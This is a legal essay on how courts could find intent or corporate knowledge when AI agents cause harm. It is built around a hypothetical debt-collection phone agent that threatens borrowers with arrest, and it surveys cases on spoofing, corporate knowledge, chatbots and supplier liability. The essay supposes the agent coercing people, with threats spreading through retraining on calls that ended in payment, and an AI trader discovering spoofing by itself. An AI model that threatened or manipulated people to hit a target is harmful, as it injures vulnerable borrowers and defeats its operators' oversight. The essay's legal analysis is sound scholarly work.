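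To prove purpose rather than just awareness, prosecutors usually need evidence about how the defendant helped. Just Security compares FedEx with Backpage, a classified-ads site whose staff rewrote prostitution ads to get them past moderation, on how detailed the help was, whether law-abiding customers received the same help, and whether the company shaped its business around the crime. These factors favor the developer in the phone-agent case, but its position would be much weaker if its engineers had read transcripts containing threats and then helped the lender make the agent more persuasive.

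### The trader and the programmer

Two prosecutions over trading software show that the same kind of design can prove one person's intent but not another's. Both involved spoofing, which is placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone trades on it. A large fake order makes supply or demand look bigger than it is, which moves the price. Congress made spoofing a crime in 2010.

Michael Coscia commissioned two programs from the programmer Jeremiah Park. To sell, the software placed a small sell order above the market price, then a series of large buy orders that pushed the price up towards it. Once the small order sold, the software canceled the large orders and ran the same scheme in reverse. Each cycle took about two-thirds of a second. Over ten weeks in 2011, the programs placed more than 450,000 large orders and earned Coscia $1.4 million.

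Park testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. The software's settings matched that request. It canceled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, as soon as someone traded on part of one, or when the small order was complete. The trading records also matched the request. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders led to trades, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-speed traders' large orders.

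Coscia argued that high-speed traders cancel 98% of their orders, so nothing distinguished his intent from theirs. Judge Kenneth Ripple (2017) upheld the conviction in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, reasoning that honest traders cancel because of something that happens after they place an order, whereas Coscia meant to cancel from the start. When investigators asked Coscia why only his large orders had certain cancellation settings, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed." But Park, who wrote the program, testified about Coscia's instructions, so Coscia could not rely on that explanation. Ripple thought that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved intent but that together they easily allowed the jury to find it. Coscia received three years in prison.

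The other case was against Jitesh Thakkar, a programmer whose company had sold custom software to Navinder Sarao, a London trader who pleaded guilty to spoofing. The software's "back-of-the-book" function kept Sarao's large orders last in the queue, so that other traders were unlikely to fill them before he canceled. Prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting Sarao's spoofing. It was the first such case they had brought against someone who was not a trader, according to *Bellwether Spoofing Case Goes to Trial in Chicago* (2019), a report from the trial by the law firm Perkins Coie.

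Sarao testified for the prosecution that Thakkar had drafted a contract showing that Sarao did not want certain orders to trade, and that Thakkar knew enough about trading to realize what the program was for. But he also conceded that the two had never agreed to spoof the market, that he had not thought of them as colluding, and that he alone decided when to place and cancel orders. Thakkar, who was not a trader and had never met Sarao in person, said he had only passed the specifications to his employees.

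The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy during the trial. Jurors could not agree on the remaining charges, with ten of twelve reportedly favoring acquittal. Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) reports that prosecutors then dropped the case. In 2020 the federal commodities regulator agreed to drop its civil charges against Thakkar too. His company accepted an injunction and agreed to pay a total of $72,600, according to the Jim Hamilton Blog (2020), which is three times the $24,200 Sarao had paid for the software.

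Both programs were designed to avoid trades on large orders, so the design does not explain the different outcomes. Park testified about how Coscia had described the software's purpose, while Thakkar's jury heard only about a software function and Sarao's guess at what Thakkar had understood. The trading records proved how each trader used the software but gave no information about its programmer. Financial interest also mattered, since Coscia kept the profits and Thakkar's company earned a flat fee.

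The comparison is imperfect. Prosecutors never charged Park, explaining that he had not known Coscia intended wrongdoing. Yet Park had heard the words "decoy" and "pump", and on the public evidence his customer had told him more than Thakkar's customer had told Thakkar. The hung jury in Thakkar's case also set no precedent, and a civil jury applying the lower standard of proof might have decided against him. Still, a software firm that builds an AI agent to a customer's order will usually be in Thakkar's position unless the customer has told it the agent's actual purpose.

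### Behavior that nobody specified

If Coscia had given a learning system an account and told it only to make money, and the system had discovered decoy orders by trial and error, Park would have had no instruction to describe. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) argues that such systems defeat the legal tests for intent. Some tests depend on whether the defendant wanted an effect, such as moving a price. Others depend on the reason for a decision, such as whether a lender rejected an applicant because of race. When a system learns a strategy from data, its designer may neither want nor predict the effect, and perhaps nobody can give the reason for the decision.

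Bathaee rejects strict liability and detailed transparency rules because he thinks they would burden small firms and discourage innovation. He proposes a sliding scale instead. The ordinary tests would apply where a human supervises a system that people can understand. As supervision and transparency decrease, the plaintiff would have less to prove about intent and causation.

A model's opacity may be a smaller obstacle to proving intent than the difficulty of connecting its behavior to a person. Jurors inferred that Coscia intended to cancel his orders from evidence that included the orders themselves, and they could study a black-box trader's orders in the same way. But those orders would show only what the software tended to do. To hold a person responsible, the plaintiff would still need evidence that the person asked for the strategy, saw it and kept it, or had reason to expect it.

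*Operational Agency* proposes treating an AI system's goals as evidence of intent, its predictions as evidence of what its makers could foresee, and its safeguards as evidence of their care. A reward function written to evade copyright protection would be direct proof of a specific intent to infringe, while an instruction to "maximize user engagement at all costs" might show only recklessness or negligence if users are harmed.

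The first of these tests works well when somebody wrote an unlawful goal, but the ordinary rules already work then. It helps little with a goal like the lender's, because wanting more borrowers to repay is lawful and there are lawful ways to achieve it.

The test based on predictions is more useful but easier to apply too broadly. If a system gave a conversation a high risk score and the company ignored it, that is good evidence, much like a drug company's own trial data. *Operational Agency* goes further and suggests treating a developer as knowing the risks reflected in its training data. A large language model has learned from much of the public internet, including articles about nearly every way to hurt or cheat someone, so on that view its developer could foresee almost any harm. Not every system makes predictions that a court could use. Ashton notes that some learning algorithms choose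 actions without explicitly predicting the results, and he imagines an algorithm that misjudges likelihoods to avoid a finding of intent.

Records of a system's predictions may also show that its maker lacked the more serious mental states. In October 2023 a self-driving car made by Cruise dragged a pedestrian who was trapped beneath it. Its sensors had tracked her, but the software classified the crash as a side collision and ordered the car to pull over. The record of that error points to bad design, but it would be weak evidence that anyone at Cruise foresaw the dragging.

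### What would show intent in the phone-agent case

An instruction to mention arrest when a borrower stalls would prove purpose about as clearly as Park's "decoy" testimony, whereas the lender's 30% goal would not. Much of the argument would be about wording between these two, such as "make them understand that this is serious", which, like the back-of-the-book function, has an innocent meaning. Earlier versions of the instructions could help to settle what the wording was for. If the software firm shipped the agent with a line forbidding any mention of arrest, and someone at the lender deleted it, that edit would be strong evidence of purpose, particularly if repayments had been disappointing that week.

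Reward settings can produce threats without anyone asking for them. Suppose the companies keep recordings, 2% of calls contain threats, and 60% of threatened borrowers pay, compared with 20% of the others. Threats then occur in 5.8% of the calls that end in payment. If the software firm retrains the agent only on those calls, and the new version copies the behavior in them, 5.8% of its calls will contain threats. The share rises to about 15.5% after a second round and 35.5% after a third. Over the three rounds, overall repayment increases from 20.8% to about 34%, and the managers' chart shows the agent beating its target.

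In this version of the case, the person who chose to retrain on successful calls did not choose threats. But at the second round, anyone who played 20 random calls would have had about a 97% chance of hearing a threat. If the manager who ordered the third round had listened to such a sample, the order would be good evidence that he wanted the threats to continue, or at least accepted them. If nobody had listened, the evidence would suggest recklessness or negligence, depending on what people suspected.

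It would matter who received the developer's evaluation report and when. A lender's manager who read it before setting the 30% goal knew of the risk, but what the manager did next would be just as important. Prohibiting threats and repeating the test would be evidence against intent, even if some threats still got through.

Logs can show people's decisions as well as events. If an automatic filter flagged 1,900 of the 2,000 threats but someone had set it to record them without blocking the calls, jurors would want to hear from that person. A passage in which the agent reasoned that threats bring in money would be weaker evidence of human intent, because it would count against a human only if someone had read it.

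Managers may also leave records in AI tools they use themselves. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that material a criminal defendant had generated with a consumer AI tool was not privileged (Gibson Dunn, *AI Privilege Waivers*, 2026). If a manager had asked a public chatbot whether the company could get away with the threats, that conversation might therefore be the clearest evidence in the case.

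### When the records are gone

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic records that it should have kept for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and cannot replace them from another source. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. The judge may tell jurors to presume that the lost information was unfavorable to that party, or decide the case against it, only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information. Gross negligence isn't enough. A borrower who needs lost transcripts to prove what the lender intended can therefore get either of these remedies only by first proving that the lender meant to keep the transcripts out of court.

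Plaintiffs sometimes persuade a court that a company let records disappear on purpose. In the antitrust litigation over Google's app store, many employees' internal chats were deleted after 24 hours by default, and Google left each employee to decide which ones to save for the case. In 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had intended to keep the chats from being used as evidence, and he told the jurors they could infer that the missing messages would have hurt the company.

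The lender's position is stronger than Google's because the lender never stored the transcripts. Rule 37(e) covers records that a party has lost, and the duty to preserve begins only when the party should expect a lawsuit. But if several of the 40 complaints had said that the borrower was consulting a lawyer, a judge might decide that the lender should have started saving its calls. Judges can also order a company to start keeping data. In 2025 a magistrate judge hearing copyright claims by *The New York Times* and others ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. But such an order cannot recover records of the 2,000 threats that the agent has already made.

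### When lawyers advise on the research

A company may refuse to hand over relevant records by claiming attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice. The crime-fraud exception removes that protection when the client uses the advice to further a crime or fraud, and some courts extend the exception to other serious misconduct.

Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court applied the exception to Meta on October 23, 2025, in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, in which the District accused Meta of misleading consumers. She reviewed four documents in which Meta's researchers described advice from its lawyers. According to two of them, the lawyers wanted researchers to remove findings that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those findings. Another concerned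 efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk of lawsuits. The researchers wrote the documents between November 2022 and July 2023, when many related lawsuits were already under way. Williams concluded that the advice probably served to obscure Meta's liability and ordered Meta to produce the documents.

The ruling is narrower than headlines suggested. Williams found only probable cause, a fairly low standard, and stated in a footnote that she was not deciding whether Meta had acted on the advice to engage in a crime, fraud or misconduct. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reported Meta's reply that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

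In January 2026 two California judges considered the same documents and refused to apply the exception. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta, describes their reasons. The federal judge had sworn statements from the employees and found that the versions from before and after the advice both still existed. The state judge in Los Angeles held that privilege covers advice about what to research next, how to describe the findings and whether to publish them, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. The Chamber itself argues that lawyers routinely tell employees to write carefully, and that almost any such advice could "obfuscate" liability in Williams's sense.

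Nevertheless, the District's highest court declined to overturn Williams's order in July 2026, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). Meta had needed to show that the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" a finding that it had used legal advice to further a fraud, so the decision does not fully endorse Williams's reasoning. In June, a magistrate judge in the federal litigation rejected another attempt to use the exception but ordered Meta to produce more versions of a disputed slide deck, as Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports.

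These rulings affect what plaintiffs could learn about AI evaluations. Suppose a company lawyer had canceled the engineer's proposal to repeat the developer's test with the lender's 30% goal. Because privilege does not cover facts, the borrowers could obtain the original 3% result and learn that someone had proposed a second test that was never run. Under the Los Angeles ruling, the lawyer's advice would stay secret, because canceling a future test destroys nothing. But jurors would need to know the reason for the cancellation to decide whether the company was avoiding the answer or saving money. The borrowers would have a better chance of obtaining the advice under Williams's approach, especially if a lawsuit was already pending when the lawyer gave it. They would also have a chance if the lawyer was making a business decision rather than giving legal advice. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the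 trial judge in the federal Meta litigation, said that she would not enforce a privilege claim where "a lawyer with a business hat on" had told a researcher to change things, the Daily Journal reported.

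## Whose knowledge counts as the company's

Suppose the borrowers win every dispute over documents and can see who at the lender knew what. A purchasing officer had read the developer's test report, which warned that the agent might threaten borrowers with arrest when given aggressive targets. The head of collections had set the 30% goal and knew how many calls the agent would make, but had never seen the report. In this version of the case, a complaints clerk also opened the 40 letters and filed them without telling anyone. All three can truthfully deny knowing that the lender was threatening people on a large scale.

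Whether the lender itself knew is a separate question. A company has no mind of its own, so courts have to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's, and they disagree.

### Adding up what employees know

Under American law, respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer") makes a company liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs, and what they learn there counts as the company's knowledge. The U.S. Supreme Court extended the doctrine to crimes in 1909, and it applies whatever the employee's rank. Legally, the lender therefore knew about the 40 complaints as soon as its clerk read them.

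That proves little about 2,000 threats, so the borrowers would want to combine the clerk's knowledge with everyone else's. The leading case for doing so is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer named McDonough repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by using several checks at once. Federal rules required the bank to report such withdrawals however many checks he used, but it failed to do so 31 times. Failing to report was a crime only if the bank acted willfully, meaning it knew of the duty to report and intended to disobey.

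The trial judge told jurors to treat the bank's knowledge as "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". If one employee knew part of the reporting rule and two others knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that a jury could then convict it merely for poor internal communications. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, approved the instruction anyway. The judges reasoned that large companies routinely divide information among their staff and cannot plead innocence on the ground that no one person had all of it.

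The court went further than the evidence required. A former teller testified that the head teller knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately skipped the report because he was "a good customer". The bank had also instructed every branch manager and head teller, in an internal memo, to count a customer's transactions together. The jury could have convicted the bank on what one employee knew, so the case is a weaker precedent than it appears for a company where no employee knew.

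Together, the purchasing officer's report and the collections head's goal show, before the first call, that some borrowers were practically certain to hear a threat. If the developer had kept its report to itself, nobody at the lender would have known about the test, and a court could not have added the developer's knowledge to the lender's unless the developer was legally the lender's agent. Dividing work among separate firms therefore gives them protection that they would not get by dividing it among departments of one company.

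The method also counts only what people know, so the 40 letters, which nobody opened in the original facts, would add nothing. The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales and payments across the United States, is stricter. It treats an organisation as having notice of information from the time the information would have reached the right person if the organisation had kept reasonable routines for passing it on. Under a rule like that, leaving the letters sealed would not help the lender. But the code does not govern crimes or collection calls, and a court that judges a company by its routines is close to judging it for negligence.

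### Adding up intent

Courts are much less willing to combine several people's states of mind into a single intention. The *Bank of New England* jurors could find that the bank had acted willfully if its failure to report came from "flagrant organizational indifference". The judge told them to consider how the bank trained its staff, whether it checked their compliance and how it responded to warnings. The First Circuit accepted this because the Supreme Court had defined willfulness under federal regulatory statutes to include indifference to their requirements.

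Fraud requires a specific intent to deceive, which is more than indifference to a reporting rule. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2009), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a finding that the big cigarette makers had defrauded smokers for decades. The companies argued that the trial judge had compared their public statements with what each company collectively knew, without finding that any particular person meant to deceive. The appeals court was also "dubious" of collective intent, and cited *Bank of New England* among the decisions supporting its doubts. It said a company's intent depends on "the wrongful intent of specific employees", meaning those who made, ordered or approved the false statement. It did not have to settle the question, because the trial judge had also found that the executives themselves knew the truth.

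To find individual intent, the court still relied heavily on what the rest of the company knew. If a company's research shows that smoking is addictive, its internal memos acknowledge this, and its chief executive then denies it in public, a judge or jury may infer that the chief executive meant to deceive, even if nobody can prove that the memos reached him. The evidence that such knowledge was common within the company was overwhelming. William Farone, who worked at Philip Morris for eighteen years, testified that he had never talked with a scientist there who denied that smoking caused disease.

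The lender's borrowers would struggle to use this inference. The government had decades of research and memos, while the borrowers can point only to what a purchasing officer and a clerk knew, and no human made, ordered or approved the arrest threats. They would do better with a statement made by a person. If the head of collections assured a regulator that the agent never threatened anyone, jurors could consider whether he believed it, given what people around him knew.

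### From the directing mind to the senior manager

For a long time, English criminal law did not count most employees' acts and knowledge as the company's. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price but had run out of the cheaper packs, and its manager, one of hundreds of Tesco shop managers, failed to notice. Tesco had a defense if the offense was the fault of "another person" and the company itself had taken proper care. The House of Lords held that the manager was another person, because only those at the top, who acted as the company's "directing mind and will", counted as Tesco.

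The Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, loosened the rule in 1995 by holding that a court may attribute a more junior person's knowledge to the company where the ordinary rule would defeat a statute's purpose. But courts kept reading the directing-mind rule narrowly and typically required the board's involvement, according to Willkie's *Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025) acknowledged that small firms were easy to charge because they often had one or two directors who oversaw everything, while prosecutors had found it difficult to identify anyone in large companies who met the criminal threshold.

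In 2023, Parliament changed the rule for economic crimes such as fraud. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extended the change to every offense from 29 June 2026. Under section 250, if a senior manager commits an offense while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the company commits it too. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in managing the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities, or in deciding how to manage it. Willkie expects this to include some regional heads and operational managers, but no court has yet tested the definition. Having good procedures is not a defense, although it is for the UK's separate offenses of failing to prevent bribery or fraud. According to a commentary on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, prosecutors need not show that the company authorized the conduct or knew about it, and they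 can still use the directing-mind rule instead.

The lender's head of collections is probably a senior manager, because collecting debts is a substantial part of a lender's business, but section 250 applies only if he personally commits the offense, with whatever mental state it requires. He knew the goal and the number of calls but nothing about threats, so on a charge that requires knowledge he committed no offense that could be attributed to the lender. If the clerk had emailed him the complaints, and he had read them and kept the agent running, both he and the lender might be guilty. Prosecutors can now rely on the offenses of managers much further down the hierarchy than they could in *Tesco*, but they still cannot combine what three people knew.

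### Reading a state of mind from a system

The Australian law professor Elise Bant thinks courts should stop searching for the guilty individual. *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (Bant, 2025) describes her model of systems intentionality, which treats a company's systems of conduct, policies and practices as its state of mind, not just as evidence of it. A court would interpret these systems objectively, by looking at how the company actually operates from day to day.

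Australia's highest court considered the idea in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Captain Cook College sold online diplomas for up to A$20,000. The government paid the fees, and students had to repay the government once they earned enough. The college used outside recruiters, who earned commission when a student stayed enrolled past the date the student's debt began. The college knew that recruiters might mislead people, or sign up people who had no computer or could not read well enough for the course.

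The college had two safeguards against this. Its staff phoned applicants about 48 hours after they applied, when the recruiter was no longer present, to check that they understood the loan. Staff also withdrew students who did not take part online and could not be reached before the cut-off date. When enrollments fell, recruiters complained that the process was "convoluted and difficult", and from September 2015 the college dropped both safeguards.

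The High Court held that this was unconscionable conduct, rejecting the college's argument that it could not be liable unless it intended the risks to come true. Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct*, another law firm's note, emphasizes that the court did not need evidence that the decision makers wanted students to be harmed. The chief operating officer of the college's parent company was also personally liable. His liability required that he knew what the college was doing, but not that he knew a court would call it unconscionable.

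Justice Michelle Gordon wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems, and Justice James Edelman reasoned similarly. Bant reads two other judgments as arguably agreeing, which would make four judges out of seven. The case supports her theory less strongly than that count suggests. Chief Justice Stephen Gageler and Justice Jayne Jagot relied on findings that key people at the college and its parent knew about both risks, so the college would probably have lost under a conventional approach. The statute also prohibits unconscionable conduct whether or not anyone intended harm.

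Bant concludes in *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, an article for general readers, that the college had "only one aim", to profit from unwitting and unsuitable students. That seems too quick, since a college with a cumbersome enrollment process might also hope to win back suitable students. Her better point is that a company that has built a safeguard knows its purpose, and so knows what it gives up by removing it.

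The lender judged its phone agent by results and left it alone with people who might not know their rights, much as the college did with its recruiters. A court following Bant would treat the 30% goal, the missing transcripts and the complaints desk that passed nothing on as parts of one system, and would not need a witness who knew about all of them. It is harder to say what state of mind that system shows. A lender that reviewed transcripts every day, then stopped when repayments stalled, would look much like the college. But a disorganized lender and a cunning one could have identical settings, and a lender that never had safeguards cannot have removed any. It would be odd to treat that lender more leniently than one that tried safeguards for a while and gave up.

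### The programmer's knowledge

When software acts alone, a court can also consider what its programmer knew, as the Singapore Court of Appeal did in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded using a program written by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off its flow of outside market prices. Lacking data, B2C2's program used its fallback prices and sold ether for about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. When B2C2 sued, Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about.

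No human at B2C2 knew anything about the trades when they happened. The majority held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from the time he wrote the program until the contract was made. Boonen, the programmer, had chosen the fallback price mainly to protect B2C2 when market data was missing. He had not expected that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, so the contracts stood. The majority stressed that these programs were deterministic and did only what they were programmed to do.

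One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. In his view, the court should have considered what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and such a trader would have recognized an obvious mistake at once.

The majority's rule fits the phone agent badly because nobody programmed the threats, and the developer, the software firm and the lender could each say that another of them was the programmer. Mance's approach fits better because anyone who heard the agent threaten a borrower with arrest over an ordinary loan would have known that something was wrong, and the lender would not benefit from having nobody listening. The drawback is that it replaces what someone knew with what a reasonable person would have realized. That may be acceptable in a contract dispute, but in criminal law it would make carelessness enough to convict someone of a crime that requires knowledge.

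### Information that only software holds

Some information never reaches a person. Suppose the lender used software to sort its mail, and the software labeled 25 of the 40 complaints "threat of arrest" and listed them on a dashboard that nobody opened. The employees' combined knowledge would not include the labels, because software is not an employee.

In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues that software can become part of a company's mind when it does the work that employees' thinking used to do. Otherwise a company could reduce its liability by replacing its staff with algorithms. He draws on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who in 1998 imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes a museum's address in a notebook and looks it up when he wants to go there. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does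 for other people, so he believes the museum is at that address even before he looks.

If every stored file counted, a large company would "know" nearly everything about its customers, and liability based on knowledge would come close to strict liability. Clark and Chalmers's example suggests a limit, since Otto always carries his notebook, consults it readily and trusts what he finds. The unopened dashboard fails that test. A risk score would pass it if the phone agent read the score before each call and used it to decide how hard to press the borrower. The deleted conversations are a harder case because the agent had each threat available during the call, but the lender's settings then erased it, as if Otto tore out each page after reading it.

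### Treating the agent like an employee

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information provided by an agent, including a chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted fares for bereaved travelers in 2022, after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The tribunal called the airline's argument a "remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

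Moffatt won about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It did not identify a careless employee or learn how the chatbot worked, because the airline provided no evidence about it. The decision binds no other court. It also does little to help a plaintiff who must prove knowledge, because Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which does not require it. The borrowers could cite the decision to argue that the agent's words were the lender's words, but they would still have to show what the lender knew.

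Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two Yale law professors, address that difficulty in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024). In their view AI programs have no intentions, so a rule that depends on intent could excuse a company that uses a program when it would have been liable if a person had done the same thing. They propose that courts either hold the program's conduct to an objective standard, such as reasonable care, or presume that the program intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts. The people and companies that design and use the program would be responsible. The lender could not then escape liability on the ground that the agent did not understand what arrest means.

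Diamantis goes further in *Employed Algorithms* (2023). He would treat an algorithm as an employee of any company that has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it, so the company would be liable for its wrongs as it is for its staff's. It would then not matter that an AI agent is not a legal person. *Operational Agency* notes that Roman law got around the same obstacle. Slaves were not legal persons either, but a master was fully liable for deals he had ordered a slave to make. If the slave was managing a fund for him, the master was liable up to its value.

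Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers the most detailed criticism. Ramakrishnan argues, against Ayres and Balkin, that an agent that can pursue ends in service of its goals has intentions in the sense the law needs, whether or not it is conscious. If an AI agent hired a hitman, a court could easily identify the wrong. Arrest threats are similar, because a human collector who made them to get money would be acting deliberately.

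Careless behavior is harder, because a court has to decide how careful the agent should have been. A court can compare a diagnostic model's error rate with that of doctors, but the comparison becomes circular once most doctors use the model. A general-purpose agent that runs a house and accidentally burns it down has no obvious human counterpart.

Ramakrishnan also thinks the analogy would focus attention on the wrong party's conduct. Suppose a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible because its developer connected it to a bad database. The model may have behaved reasonably, given the information it had, while the developer did not. The analogy could also create perverse incentives. To prevent misuse of a dangerous ability, a developer might either train the model to refuse suspicious requests or check the identity of everyone who wants access. A developer liable for the model's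 carelessness would have some reason to prefer training, even where identity checks would work as well or better.

The employer rule also would not cover every wrong. A shopping agent might defraud a stranger in an exchange unrelated to its task, which an employer could call outside the scope of the job. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, it no longer controls the model. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a charity that trains a young man who later commits a wrong while working for somebody else.

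Neither problem would help the lender, because its agent made the threats to do its job, and the lender set the agent's goal and kept the money. The software firm might also count as an employer, since it controls the agent's instructions and earns a fee, but its position is less clear. The developer is a weaker candidate still, because it never assigned the agent any work.

The borrowers have a particular reason to want an employer rule. Many of them lost money or sleep but were not physically injured, and American negligence law usually offers nothing for purely financial loss or emotional distress unless the parties had a special relationship. Ramakrishnan concedes that making companies liable for their agents' deliberate wrongs would fill much of this gap. He would prefer to widen the duty of care in negligence, partly because other firms can contribute to the harm without being anyone's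 employer. An outside tester that was paid to examine the phone agent but never tried it with an aggressive goal would be one example.

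## When a supplier answers for its customers' wrongs

Even if an employer rule does not apply to the developer in the phone-agent case, the borrowers could argue that the developer took part in the lender's wrong by supplying the model, and that the software firm did so by supplying the agent. American courts have heard the same argument about suppliers of sugar, morphine, rifles and internet connections. They have mostly asked whether the supplier wanted the buyer's wrong to succeed or merely knew that some buyers would do wrong.

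### Ordinary goods and suspicious orders

In the late 1930s, federal prosecutors in upstate New York charged merchants who sold sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers with joining the distillers' conspiracy. A jury convicted them, but Judge Learned Hand, of the federal appeals court in New York, threw out the convictions. He thought that a seller who knows what the buyer is doing is not an accomplice unless he does something to "promote" the venture and "make it his own". In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld his decision on a narrower ground, that the merchants may have known their customers ran illegal stills but the evidence did not show they knew of a conspiracy. Justice Elena Kagan repeated Hand's broader rule in the Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025).

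In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy that supplied morphine to John Tate, a small-town doctor who distributed it illegally. The average physician needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Tate was buying 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. The company gave him special discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, although the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source.

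The justices distinguished *Falcone* partly because anyone could buy sugar, while the law restricted morphine, so a seller could learn much more from the size of a morphine order. Most AI services are more like sugar, but a voice-cloning company can learn something from an account that copies thousands of strangers' voices a month. If it responds with a volume discount, it starts to resemble Direct Sales.

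Copyright law takes a similar position. Film studios sued Sony because owners of its Betamax video recorder copied television programs. In 1984 the Supreme Court borrowed a rule from patent law and held that selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable if the equipment is capable of substantial lawful use, such as recording a program to watch later.

Grokster and StreamCast relied on that rule. They distributed software that people used to swap files, mostly copyrighted music and films, and they could not control it once users had it. The Supreme Court ruled against them in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). The Betamax rule stops courts from presuming intent merely because a company sells a product with lawful uses, but courts may still consider other evidence of intent. A company that distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe" is liable for its users' infringement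 if it has shown that aim through clear statements or other active steps.

*U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) describes three kinds of evidence that persuaded the justices. Both companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, a music-sharing service that lawsuits had forced to close. Neither had tried to develop a filter. Both sold advertising, so they earned more when people used the software more. The Court cautioned that neither the lack of a filter nor the advertising revenue would be enough by itself. It also gave weight to advertisements that StreamCast had drafted, whether or not the public ever saw them, because they showed what the company wanted.

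An AI developer that has weak filters and charges by usage matches Grokster on two of the three facts that counted against it. A plaintiff would still need evidence like Grokster's pursuit of Napster's users.

### Knowing that some customers do harm

On New Year's Day 2017, an ISIS gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal law that allows American victims of terrorism to sue anyone who "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that ISIS had recruited and raised money on the platforms for years, and that the companies knew and did too little about it.

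The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). According to a university summary of the case, Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the justices read the statute to require "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong. Justice Clarence Thomas described the companies' relationship with ISIS as the same one they had with a billion other users, "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent". The family had not alleged that ISIS used the platforms to plan the Reina attack. They could also have won by showing help so pervasive that it amounted to assisting every ISIS attack, but they did not.

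The family argued that the companies actively helped ISIS because their algorithms recommended its videos to people likely to be interested. Thomas answered that the algorithms matched any content with any user likely to view it. He treated this uniform matching as evidence that the companies had no preference for any content, and the same reasoning would help the developer of a general-purpose model.

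In the gun case, Mexico sued seven American gun makers, alleging that a small minority of dealers sold most of the guns that reached Mexican drug cartels and that the makers knew which dealers they were. A federal statute bars most lawsuits against gun makers over crimes committed with their guns, but makes an exception for a maker that knowingly violated a gun law. To fit the exception, Mexico claimed that the makers had aided and abetted the dealers' illegal sales.

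Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court in June 2025, had "little doubt" that some dealers made illegal sales and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had not identified any illegal transaction or named the rogue dealers, and it gave no reason to believe that the manufacturers could name them. The manufacturers sold to wholesalers, which sold to dealers, so they would have had to track businesses two levels down. They also treated rogue and honest dealers alike, whereas Direct Sales had pressed Tate to buy more. Kagan added that it was "far from clear" that selling to a known rogue dealer on ordinary terms could ever be enough for liability.

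Mexico also complained that the manufacturers did not monitor dealers or ban bulk sales, and that they made guns with serial numbers that criminals could scratch off. Kagan called this nonfeasance, a failure to act, which rarely supports aiding-and-abetting liability unless the defendant had a duty to act. A plaintiff who complains that a developer does not monitor its customers, or does not mark AI-generated audio so that investigators can trace it, would face the same objection.

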